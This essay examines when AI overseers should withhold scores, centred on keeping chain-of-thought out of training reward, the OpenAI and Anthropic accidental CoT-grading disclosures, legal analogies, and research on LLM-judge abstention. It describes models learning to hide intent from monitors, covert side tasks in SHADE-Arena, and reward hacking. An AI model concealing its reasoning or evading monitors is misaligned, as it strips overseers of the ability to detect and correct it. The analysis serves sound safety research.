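An overseer may have a clear standard, the authority to apply it and all the facts it needs, and still have a reason not to score, because training a model on the score may damage what the score measures. The clearest example is OpenAI's policy of keeping a model's chain of thought out of the reward during training, while monitors still read it. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may stop showing its real reasoning.

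### Why the reasoning is worth protecting

In ordinary training, a grader scores the model's answer, and the model keeps whatever reasoning helped it produce a good answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think what it wants without being punished for "thought crimes". It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

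The company built 13 evaluations to measure this. Some make a controlled change to the model's task and check whether a monitor can identify from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions, which human experts list in advance, and check whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only actions and final answers. They did badly on one task about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

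A model's chain of thought (CoT) is useful partly because models are bad at controlling it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) found little control in any of the leading reasoning models it tested. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an earlier recommendation from OpenAI's researchers against "applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models."

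The policy prohibits only reward, so a monitor that reads a plan to delete a company's records may still block the command. The model learns nothing from the block unless someone later trains it on that verdict.

### OpenAI's accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its own rule by letting LLM graders see the chains of thought of the models they were grading in some of the training for recent models. It found the problem by running an automatic detection system it had developed on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, examines the disclosure in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Redwood saw a draft and got OpenAI to add several missing facts. The released models affected included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the faulty grader scored 1.5 per cent of trajectories (complete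 attempts at a task).

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably did little harm. It found no measurable difference between the rewards given by graders that could see the reasoning and those given by graders that could not. The models' monitorability scores also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and got the same result, but it did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one used more affected samples than any of the released models had, and the features of the reasoning that OpenAI checked did not change substantially.

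This is good evidence against a large effect. A small effect is harder to exclude, because two graders with slightly different instructions sometimes disagree anyway. If they disagree 3 per cent of the time, nobody would notice that seeing the reasoning had changed another 1 per cent of verdicts. One per cent of 1.5 per cent is 0.015 per cent. Redwood guesses that the whole training run might have come to ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and 0.015 per cent of that is 1.5 billion, which could be more training than in nearly all the published research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the real figure but keeps it secret for commercial reasons.

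The review also describes how the damage could have escaped the tests. Suppose a model mentioned a wish for power in one affected trajectory in a thousand, and the grader marked it down only then. The model might learn to stop mentioning this but otherwise reason as before, so its monitorability score would stay the same. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3 per cent chance that the accident suppressed something like this, and writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the accident had caused. Even in the bad case, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful. Developers would mainly have lost an early sign that its goals were wrong.

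These estimates are one reviewer's judgment, but the criticism behind them is sound. OpenAI tested whether the reasoning was still informative in general, whereas the remarks developers most need to see may be very rare.

### Anthropic's accidents

A month earlier, Anthropic had reported a similar error in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8 per cent of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, the code that calculates rewards had access to the chain of thought. The error was confined to operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning.

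It wasn't the first such error. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two others. A separate fault had shown graders the reasoning in less than 0.01 per cent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of the older Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. The article also praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's disclosure came soon afterwards, so even well-informed outsiders could not tell that the rule had failed there.

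Anthropic later revised its figures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes the company's August 2026 estimates of the share of episodes affected:

| Model | Episodes in which the reasoning leaked into training |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The August figure for Mythos Preview is lower than April's 8 per cent, perhaps because it counts only leaked episodes that Anthropic later trained on. Mowshowitz treats all these figures as lower bounds. Anthropic admitted that it had found more leaks after thinking almost all of them were fixed.

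By his account, Anthropic also came to believe that the leaks had made Mythos Preview substantially harder to monitor. The evidence comes from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. In April, Anthropic had reported that the success rate in cases with long chains of thought rose from about zero for earlier models to about 3.8 per cent for Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview was also much more capable than earlier models, so this comparison can't show how much of the rise came from the leaks.

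### How courts protect deliberation

The closest legal rules are rules of evidence, not justiciability. They limit what a court may ask about someone's thinking, but the court can still decide the case.

*United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock dealers at the Kansas City stockyards. A trial court let the dealers' lawyers question him at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that the court should never have allowed this questioning. Lawyers may not cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and Frankfurter thought an official who decides a case after a hearing deserved the same protection. The Court still reviewed the rates themselves and upheld them.

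In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), two men convicted of fraud asked for a new trial after a juror told their lawyer that the jury had been "one big party". Jurors had reportedly drunk at lunch, used marijuana and cocaine, and slept through afternoons of the trial. The Supreme Court voted five to four not to let jurors testify about this. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor feared that jurors would stop speaking frankly, and would avoid unpopular verdicts, if the losing side could question them afterwards. She pointed to other protections: lawyers question jurors before they are chosen, the judge can watch them in court, and a juror can report another before the verdict.

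O'Connor's worry about frankness closely resembles OpenAI's, since people who expect others to examine their deliberations may start deliberating for show. But the legal rules mostly keep courts from looking at the deliberations at all, while OpenAI's rule lets monitors look. In *Tanner*, the legal rules meant that a possibly drunk jury's verdict stood.

The law also makes exceptions, and courts may inquire into an official's thinking after a strong showing of bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The records showed that he had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. Chief Justice Roberts concluded that Ross's reason was contrived,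 on the same day that he closed the federal courts to partisan gerrymandering claims in *Rucho*.

*Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017) made an exception for juries. Two jurors reported that a third had argued for convicting the defendant of a sexual offence because he was Mexican. The Court held that when a juror clearly states that he relied on racial stereotypes or hostility to convict, the trial court must be allowed to consider evidence of that statement.

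In both cases the deliberations were used to question the decision. The Court sent Ross's decision back to his department and gave Peña-Rodriguez a chance to challenge his conviction. Neither ruling punished anyone for what they had thought. A monitor does much the same when it blocks an agent's command because the agent's reasoning reveals a plan to steal data.

These exceptions give people a reason to hide their motives. A future secretary can leave evidence of them out of the file, and a prejudiced juror can keep quiet. Courts can tolerate this because most people serve on few juries and get little practice. A model, however, may go through millions of training episodes, each of which adjusts it slightly towards whatever earned reward. An exception that let graders punish only the worst reasoning would therefore be riskier in training than in court, since a monitor most needs to see that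 reasoning.

### Does the rule leave bad reasoning uncorrected?

A grader that ignores a model's plan to cheat misses a chance to correct it in training. In a passage quoted by thezvi, OpenAI concedes that penalising bad reasoning may improve performance in the short run, but the researchers found that it did not eliminate all misbehaviour and could lead a model to hide its intent.

The usual reply is that a grader can still score the result. If a model plans to fake a test and then fakes it, the grader can fail the faked test without mentioning the plan. If the model considers faking the test but does the work properly, there may be nothing to correct.

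This works only if the grader can recognise a bad result. Anthropic reports that its training monitors did not reliably catch a model stating a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. In such a case, scoring the result rewards the cheating, which may be visible only in the reasoning. An engineer who reads there that the model has found a loophole can close it without rewarding or punishing the reasoning that revealed it. Anthropic describes this as the appropriate response to cheating that it detects in training.

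Scoring results also affects the reasoning somewhat. OpenAI notes that a model may learn to avoid lines of thought that tend to lead to low-scoring answers. Redwood thinks that this spillover and the training of new models on the outputs of old ones may each matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. It warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on the ban.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an exception to the ban. They reward a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output, using a quantity called mutual information. In general form, for a chain of thought C and an output O, it is

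I(C; O) = H(O) − H(O | C)

H(O) measures how uncertain a reader is about the output before seeing the reasoning, and H(O | C) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a model is equally likely to cheat or not, and its reasoning always reveals which it will do, the reasoning provides one bit of information about whether it will cheat. A model that writes that it will cheat, and then does, gets the same reward as one that writes that it will work honestly, and then does. The method therefore gives the model no direct reason to make its reasoning look innocent, and it doesn't need a monitor's judgment.

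The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. But reasoning can predict an answer without revealing the motive for it. If a shopping chatbot writes "I will recommend the $950 dishwasher", a reader can predict its recommendation but still doesn't know why it ignored the cheaper one. The result is a good reason to narrow the ban to rewards for the content of the reasoning, at least in experiments. Developers would need to see that the method also preserves evidence of motives before using it on their strongest models.

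### A test for refusing to reward

Developers use measurements to improve a model and to find out what it is like. When a measurement is very close to the goal, they can use the same measurement for both. A model that learns to write proofs that pass a reliable proof checker has learned to write correct proofs. A chain of thought is different because its value lies in what it reveals about the model's intentions, and a model can change the words without changing those intentions.

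So an overseer should keep a measurement out of the reward if it is valuable mainly because training doesn't affect it, and the model could improve the score without improving what the score is supposed to indicate.

| Measurement | Main value | Should training reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proof passes a proof checker | The correct proof itself | Yes |
| What a chain of thought says about the model's plans | Evidence of its intentions | No |
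| How a model behaves in a test where it could safely cheat | Evidence of how it behaves elsewhere | No |
| How evenly a model treats a fixed set of political requests | Evidence of how it treats other requests | Not on those requests; train on different ones |

Anthropic applies a similar idea when its monitoring or audits turn up a problem. Staff build a simple, fixed evaluation that recreates the problem and use it to compare possible remedies. The training data for the remedy comes from a third set of situations. The original monitoring and audits stay outside this process, so staff can still use them to check whether the remedy worked in general or only taught the model to pass the simple evaluation.

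The separation is never complete, because people act on what the monitoring finds. If a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the most innocent-looking reasoning, it has selected for innocent-looking reasoning without rewarding it. Choosing one version from ten exerts far less selection pressure than millions of rewards, but a developer that does this for every model will gradually make the reasoning less useful as evidence.

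The answer to the test can also change. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. Better base models can do more without writing their reasoning down, and reinforcement learning can make them better at controlling what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but if its prediction is right, a ban on grading the reasoning will not be enough to keep it useful as evidence. Developers therefore have to keep measuring monitorability, because the ban protects nothing once the reasoning no longer predicts behaviour. Somebody else should check the result, since a company that wanted to start grading would benefit from finding that the evidence was already worthless.

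### Catching breaches

None of these accidents required anyone to decide to break the rule. Redwood speculates that many teams at Anthropic were building training tasks, any of them could expose the reasoning by mistake, and nobody was responsible for checking them all. It suggests that somebody should read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. The chance of catching a leak this way depends on p, the share of samples affected:

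chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^100

If a leak affected 8 per cent of samples, the reader would almost certainly find it. At 1.5 per cent, the chance of finding it is about 78 per cent, and at 0.01 per cent, the rate of the earlier Opus 4.6 fault, it is about 1 per cent. A 95 per cent chance at that lowest rate would require checking some 30,000 samples, which a program can do but people won't.

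Redwood also proposes an automatic test that alters only the chain of thought in a trajectory and checks whether the reward changes. This catches leaks that clearly affect the score, but it could miss a grader whose scores are only occasionally affected by the reasoning it reads, a possibility that OpenAI's own tests left open. A developer should therefore also scan the grader's input for any reasoning text, even if the score doesn't change. Redwood estimates that a process for catching most faulty tasks before training would have taken Anthropic a couple of weeks of one person's work.

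Outsiders know about these breaches only because the companies disclosed them, and can check little of what the companies say. The Redwood reviewer found OpenAI's analysis reasonable assuming the company was reporting its evidence fairly, but "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed it was choosing evidence to reassure people. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that one of the worrying scenarios was unlikely but could not share the reason.

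METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and they did not change their conclusions. But when a company holds a veto, readers can't know whether it has suppressed a worse review. METR expects different terms in future. A company could keep the right to remove trade secrets and security details but give up the right to block publication.

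## Can overseers be trusted to know when to refuse?

A good test for when to refuse is of little use if the overseer applies it badly or dishonestly. An overseer may be unable to tell which of its verdicts are likely to be wrong, or it may benefit from refusing to give one. Engineers have mostly studied the first problem, and lawyers the second.

### When refusing costs less than scoring

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the basic rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Such a machine could guess at a smudged letter, or it could reject the letter and leave it to a clerk. Suppose an overseer has confidence p that its verdict is right, a wrong verdict costs L, and a refusal costs c. Scoring has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and refusing costs c for certain. The overseer should therefore refuse if

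p < 1 − c/L

In a spot check, a developer grades a few hundred answers to see how a model is doing. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong verdict and 2 for a refusal, the confidence threshold for scoring is 0.8. A judge that is 90 per cent confident should give a score, because the average penalty is 1 for scoring and 2 for refusing.

A wrong verdict in training does more harm, because the model learns from it and may repeat the mistake in thousands of later answers. If that harm is 40 units and the harm from a refusal is still 2, the threshold rises to 0.95. The same judge, at 90 per cent confidence, should now refuse, since scoring would do 4 units of harm on average.

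Chow's rule may also explain why AI models are reluctant to abstain. Many training tasks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Refusing then scores the same as being wrong, so c equals L, the threshold is zero, and a guess is always worth making. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, such as maths problems with necessary facts removed. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less, on average, than the models they came from. They often gave a definite answer even when their own reasoning expressed doubt. These models are now old, and they were answering questions rather than grading, but developers train LLM judges in much the same way.

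### Setting the threshold from data

The rule works only if p is accurate, and an LLM judge's confidence is usually too high. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) measured this in *Trust or Escalate* for judges that pick the better of two answers. On AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, GPT-4-turbo agreed with human preferences 72 per cent of the time. Its confidence in its choices was off by 22 percentage points on average, nearly always too high, so its typical confidence was about 94 per cent. At that level it would score almost everything in the spot check, with an average loss of about 2.8 a case, compared with 2 if it refused every case.

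Jung and colleagues devised a way to set the threshold so that a judge's agreement with people stays above a chosen level.

1. **Estimate confidence.** Show the judge a few preferences from one human rater and ask for its verdict, then repeat this with examples from several other raters. The average probability is the confidence, so it is low if the simulated raters disagree. On AlpacaEval this cut GPT-4-turbo's average error from 22 points to about 10.
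2. **Choose a target.** For example, the judge should agree with the majority of human raters on at least 85 per cent of the cases it scores.
3. **Set the threshold.** Take about 500 cases that people have already rated. Start with a threshold near 1 and lower it gradually. At each step, count how often the judge disagrees with people on the cases it would score, and calculate how high the true rate could plausibly be. Stop before that upper limit passes 15 per cent.
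4. **Score, escalate or abstain.** A cheap judge scores the cases above its threshold and passes the rest to a stronger judge, which has its own threshold. If the strongest judge isn't confident enough either, the case gets no score.

The upper limit in the third step protects against samples that understate the disagreement rate by chance. If a judge disagrees with people on 20 of 200 cases, the observed rate is 10 per cent, but the true rate could easily be 13 per cent. A developer who tolerates 15 per cent disagreement could accept this judge, but one who tolerates only 10 per cent could not.

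In symbols, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with the human majority | judge gives a score) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the rate of disagreement the developer will accept. It can still fail if the 500 labelled cases happen to be unrepresentative, and the researchers set the chance of this at 10 per cent. They then repeated each experiment 1,000 times with different random samples.

| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
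|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Comparing chatbot answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The judges left more than a third of the cases unscored to guarantee that they met the target. A simpler rule is to let GPT-4 score whenever its confidence is at least 85 per cent. On the chatbot answers, this rule covered 95 per cent of the cases but met the target in only one run in a thousand.

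The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues set the thresholds on answers from some chatbots and applied them to answers from others, and the thresholds still met the target in more than 90 per cent of runs. They didn't try this during training, which is a harsher test because it pushes a model towards whatever the judge rewards, including answers that the judge confidently overrates. The labelled cases gradually become out of date, so a developer would have to keep collecting new ones.

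The guarantee also holds only on average. A judge can reach 85 per cent agreement overall while agreeing with people on 90 per cent of ordinary requests and only half of medical ones, if one request in eight is medical. And the agreement is with the majority view, which may be wrong or may have won only six to five over an equally good answer.

To see whether the judges abstained on the right cases, the researchers collected three to five human ratings for each pair of chatbot answers. On average, 90 per cent of raters sided with the majority on the pairs that the judges scored, and 82 per cent did on the pairs left unscored. Random ratings would have produced about 69 to 75 per cent, because a small group always has a majority of some size. The unscored pairs are therefore probably a mixture of questions that really divide people, which lack a standard, and questions with a clear answer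 that the judges couldn't find.

### Confident about the same mistakes

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tried a similar arrangement with newer models in 2026. A decision model, which returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, judged first. Its confident verdicts stood, and the others went to an LLM judge.

The confidence of Jev, one of the two decision models, was only loosely related to whether its verdicts were correct. On six of the seven sets of graded ratings, a randomly chosen correct verdict had higher confidence than a randomly chosen error 57 to 70 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. On the seventh set, essays by people learning English, this happened 49 per cent of the time.

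Passing on the doubtful cases saved money but added little accuracy. With the vendors' cheaper LLM judges as the second stage, no combination beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. They traced this to errors the judges shared. They took Jev's twelve most confident errors from each of the seven sets and checked three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. In 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96 per cent, the LLM judge gave the same wrong answer as Jev. If the judges had made their errors independently, about half would have matched. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the match rate was 86.5 per cent.

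Some of these "errors" may not be errors, because the human raters had often disagreed about the items too. But if several judges are confidently wrong about the same thing, neither a confidence threshold nor a second judge will catch the mistake. To find it, somebody has to check confident verdicts against a source other than the judges.

### How often do judges refuse?

Strong LLM judges seldom abstain when they have the option. In the same study, each of the three main LLM judges abstained on fewer than 1 per cent of 3,414 graded verdicts, partly because their instructions discouraged it. The judges were told to use "cannot assess" rarely on yes-or-no criteria, and not to choose "not applicable" on graded criteria if they were uncertain but had some evidence.

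*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* allows a fairer comparison, because ten physicians and nine LLM raters had the same option and nearly the same instructions. They graded five AI models' short answers to exam-style medical questions. The table compares the physicians with five of the nine LLM raters. The last column covers 200 questions that all ten physicians had graded, and shows how often each LLM rater agreed with the physicians' consensus and how often each physician agreed with the other nine.

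| Rater | Abstained on the easiest questions | Abstained on the hardest questions | Agreement with consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% | 69.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the consensus almost as often as a physician did, but it disagreed on about one answer in eight and never abstained. The two models that abstained most were also the least accurate, and one of them abstained less on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

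The instructions allowed a rater to abstain only for lack of medical expertise. Most of the physicians worked in neurology, so they had an obvious reason to abstain on questions from other specialties, whereas a general-purpose model has no specialty to mark where its knowledge ends. The physicians also can't all have been using the same threshold, because on the hardest questions the abstention rates of the middle half ranged from 7 to 41 per cent of answers.

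The study doesn't show whether anyone's abstentions fell on their likely errors. *MM-JudgeBias* comes closer, because its researchers removed evidence on purpose and so knew when a judge had too little to go on. Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, gave AI judges an image, a question about it and an answer to score from 1 to 10. They then replaced the image with a black one, deleted the question, or did both, and asked for a new score. If the old score was y and the new one is ŷ, the judge's sensitivity is

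(y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

or zero if the score didn't fall. A judge that drops to the lowest score gets 1. With both the image and the question gone, GPT-5.1 averaged only 0.20. At that rate an answer that had earned a 9 would still get about 7.4, although the judge could no longer tell what the answer was about.

Lee and colleagues then let three judges answer "N/A" if the evidence was insufficient or inconsistent. The judges used this option on 17, 26 and 7 per cent of all samples.

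| Judge | Sensitivity to missing evidence, forced to score | Sensitivity on the cases it still scored with "N/A" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.31 | 0.18 |

This check was meant to show that the results didn't depend on forcing judges to score, but it also suggests which cases the judges left out. Sensitivity fell when abstentions were excluded, so the judges had probably abstained mostly where they would otherwise have given a low score. In the other cases they didn't notice anything was missing and kept giving high scores, since a judge can use an "N/A" option only when it recognises the problem.

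### A reason to refuse that has nothing to do with confidence

In Chow's rule, somebody has to choose L, the loss from a wrong score, and c, the penalty for refusing. A developer in a hurry will set c too high, and the overseer will score cases it should refuse. But if a score might embarrass the developer, the developer benefits from a refusal. That makes c negative and puts the threshold 1 − c/L above 1, so no confidence is high enough to justify a score. More accurate judges can't solve this problem, because somebody still has to choose L and c.

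Courts have the same problem because they rule on the limits of their own power. In *Baker*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that deciding what the Constitution leaves to another branch is "a responsibility of this Court as ultimate interpreter of the Constitution". The traditional safeguard is a duty to decide. *War Powers and Political Questions* (1977) quotes Chief Justice John Marshall, who wrote in 1821 that a court commits treason to the Constitution if it either turns away a case within its power or seizes power it lacks.

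Alexander Bickel thought that judges needed more freedom than this. *In Defense of the Political Question Doctrine* (Mulhern, 1988) sets out his argument. Bickel believed that courts exist to hold government to lasting principles, and that they can do this well only if they can choose when to rule. A court that declines to rule can leave a policy in place without endorsing it while the public debates it. Bickel even read *Baker* this way, as the Court putting the question of fair districts to Tennessee's politicians without answering it.

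Bickel's reasons for a court to decline to rule were largely about the judges themselves. An issue might be too strange for any principle to settle, or so momentous that it upset their judgment. They might fear that people would obey a ruling that deserved to be ignored. As unelected officials, they might also doubt their right to decide at all. Bickel admitted that some of these doubts arise in every constitutional case, so they give an outsider little help in telling whether a court declined to rule for good reason or for convenience.

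Gerald Gunther, another constitutional scholar, attacked the argument in *The Subtle Vices of the "Passive Virtues"* (1964), summing up Bickel's position as "100% insistence on principle, 20% of the time". The Supreme Court is free to choose which petitions it hears, so it may consider timing when choosing. But rules such as standing and ripeness are law, and judges have to apply them even when the result is awkward. Gunther argued that a court that bends those rules to avoid a difficult case violates its principles to protect its reputation for being principled.

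Louis Henkin, an expert on constitutional and foreign relations law, doubted in 1976 that the political question doctrine existed as a separate doctrine. He reviewed the cases the Court had supposedly refused to decide and argued that it had usually either ruled on the merits, by finding that the other branch had acted within its powers, or dismissed the claim on familiar procedural grounds. He called the doctrine "an unnecessary, deceptive packaging of several established doctrines".

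Mulhern thinks that Henkin went too far. According to Henkin, the householder in *Luther* never claimed that the Constitution required anyone to reject Rhode Island's old government. Mulhern checked the summary of the lawyers' arguments and found that the householder's lawyers had argued at length that the people had a right to replace that government and had done so. The Court declined to answer them. So some refusals do leave the merits open, but Henkin's suspicion is still useful. Anyone who has to decide who is right in order to refuse should state that decision and defend it.

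### North Carolina changes its answer

After *Rucho* barred federal courts from deciding partisan gerrymandering claims, voters challenged North Carolina's next maps under the state constitution. In February 2022 the North Carolina Supreme Court ruled in *Harper v. Hall* that state courts could decide such claims, and it struck down the maps. The court's four Democrats formed the majority, and its three Republicans dissented.

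That November, Republicans won both seats up for election and took a five-to-two majority on the court. The new majority agreed to rehear the case, which the court very rarely does. In April 2023 it ruled, again along party lines, that partisan gerrymandering claims are non-justiciable under the state constitution.

The 2023 majority gave reasons much like those in *Rucho*. It found no standard of partisan fairness in the state constitution, which assigns map-drawing to the legislature. It also had some evidence that the 2022 test was hard to apply, since a trial court had approved the legislature's revised state senate map under that test and the supreme court had then rejected it. Justice Anita Earls, dissenting, replied that the law and the evidence had not changed and that only the court's membership had.

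The votes show that a finding of "no manageable standard" can depend on who is looking for one. They don't show which court was wrong, because each majority helped its own party. The refusal also had a large effect. In 2022, under a map drawn at the courts' direction, each party won seven congressional seats. The legislature then drew a new map, and Republicans won ten of the fourteen seats in 2024.

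The refusal was also harder to check than the court's 2022 ruling on the maps. In that ruling, the court had to commit itself to reasons that anyone could later apply to a map drawn by Democrats. The new majority only had to keep refusing such cases to be consistent.

### When a developer decides what cannot be scored

An AI developer has more control over its own refusals than those judges had. It usually writes the rubric, chooses the judge and sees the results first, and it can drop a measure without publishing an opinion or a dissent.

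Suppose a developer reports how often each of its models flatters users, and its newest model does much worse than the last one. The staff investigate, find that raters disagree about what counts as flattery, and conclude that there is no manageable standard for judging it. They may be right, but the raters presumably disagreed just as much when the older model got a good score, and nobody withdrew that score.

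Bickel's argument does support one kind of silence. A developer may have good reason to keep a test's questions secret, because publishing them would let anyone train a model to pass. But the developer can still run the test and let an outsider see the results. Gunther's objection applies if the developer stays silent for commercial reasons but says the behaviour can't be measured. Henkin's applies if a release review marks a risk "not assessed" and then approves the release, because the review has treated the risk as if it had passed.

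An LLM judge can also be biased towards its own answers without anyone intending it. In the German clinical study, five of the judges also graded their own answers, and four of them rated those answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The study didn't test whether judges also abstain in their own favour. A judge with this bias could decline to score an answer that deserved to fail, so developers should compare how often their judge abstains on their own models' answers and on those of competitors' models.

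### Checking the refusals

Whoever refuses to score a decision should record a reason specific enough to be proved wrong. "Raters disagreed on 40 per cent of cases after a second look" is a better reason than "cannot assess" because somebody else can repeat the exercise. The developer should also set its rules for refusing before it sees the results, and apply any new rule to its older models. In the flattery example, it would then have to withdraw the good score along with the bad one.

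A written reason isn't enough by itself, because a person can invent one, as the Commerce Secretary did for his census question. An LLM judge's explanation may also have little to do with its verdict. The two reasoning models Kirichenko and colleagues examined often gave definite answers after reasoning that included expressions of doubt.

The refusals therefore need a reviewer who gains nothing from them and can order a score. The reviewer should choose which refusals to examine, because a developer would offer its best ones. A judge from another company would avoid the first judge's bias towards its own answers but may well make the same mistakes, so people should review at least some of the cases.

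The strongest check is to have human raters score a sample of the refused cases blind. The judge records a verdict on every case, but nobody acts on its verdicts in the cases it refuses. Later, a program picks refused cases at random and mixes them with scored ones. The raters grade the whole batch without knowing which cases the judge refused.

| What the raters find | What it suggests |
|---|---|
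| The judge's withheld verdicts were wrong much more often than its scores | It abstains on the right cases |
| Its withheld verdicts were wrong about as often as its scores | It might as well abstain at random |
| Raters agree with one another on the refused cases as well as on the scored ones | There was a standard after all |
| Refused answers fail more often than scored ones, and the gap is wider for the developer's own model than for its competitors' | The refusals may be hiding bad results |

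The last row needs the comparison with competitors because even an honest judge will refuse to score many wrong answers. In the clinical study, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 76 per cent of the easiest questions correctly and 47 per cent of the hardest. A judge that abstained only on the hardest questions would leave out a disproportionate share of Gemini's wrong answers, even if it did not favour Gemini.

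A small sample can catch serious abuse. If 10 per cent of scored answers fail and 30 per cent of refused ones do, grading 100 of each is enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference. If the figures are 10 and 14 per cent, the raters would need to grade at least 500 of each.

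## What happens to decisions that nobody scores?

An overseer that gives no verdict still affects what happens next. When a court declines a case, the challenged law or official action stays in force, so the refusal favours whoever acted first. If officials have done nothing, their inaction continues.

### The prisoners and the drug agency

In the early 1980s, several prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the Food and Drug Administration. They argued that the agency had never approved the drugs for executions, that untrained staff would probably administer them, and that death might be slow and painful. They wanted the agency to put warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and recommend prosecutions. The agency refused. Its commissioner doubted that he had the power to intervene and said he would not use it even if he did, because the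 agency generally acted in this area only against a serious danger to public health or a blatant fraud.

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court considered an agency's refusal to enforce a law, which an appeals court had found irrational. Justice William Rehnquist wrote for eight justices that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals. He reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation, and that it knows better than a judge which ones deserve its staff and money. He added that an agency doesn't use force against anyone's liberty or property when it does nothing, and that when it does act, a court has something to examine.

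Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose, but he would have reviewed the agency's refusal and upheld it, because the agency had reasonably explained that it had more pressing problems than a practice affecting about 200 people. He objected that under Rehnquist's presumption a court could not step in even if the agency's reason was a sham, because discretion "can be a veil for laziness, corruption, incompetency". He also rejected the idea that inaction is less harmful than action, since legislatures created such agencies partly because a government's failure to act can hurt people as badly as anything it does.

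The agency and the Court both turned the prisoners down without settling whether the law allowed the drugs, and the states could go on using them.

Rehnquist did not say whether courts could review a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that an agency abandons its duties. Justice Brennan, who joined his opinion, thought the presumption should not protect a pattern of ignoring clear law, or a refusal obtained by a bribe. Forty years later the limit is still unsettled, according to *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025). The distinction between a single refusal and a general policy is still useful for AI oversight. An LLM judge may have good reasons for leaving one answer unscored, but leaving every answer on a subject unscored is a policy that somebody should have to defend.

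### One unscored answer in training

In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model answers the same request several times. The training program subtracts the average reward for those answers from each answer's reward. The difference determines whether training makes the model more or less likely to give that answer, and by how much.

Suppose a model gives four answers. The judge scores three of them 1, 1 and 0, and refuses to score the fourth. The developer then has to decide how to handle the missing score.

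| Treatment of the unscored answer | Average reward | Push on each passing answer | Push on the failing answer | Push on the unscored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Drop it | 0.67 | +0.33 | −0.67 | none |
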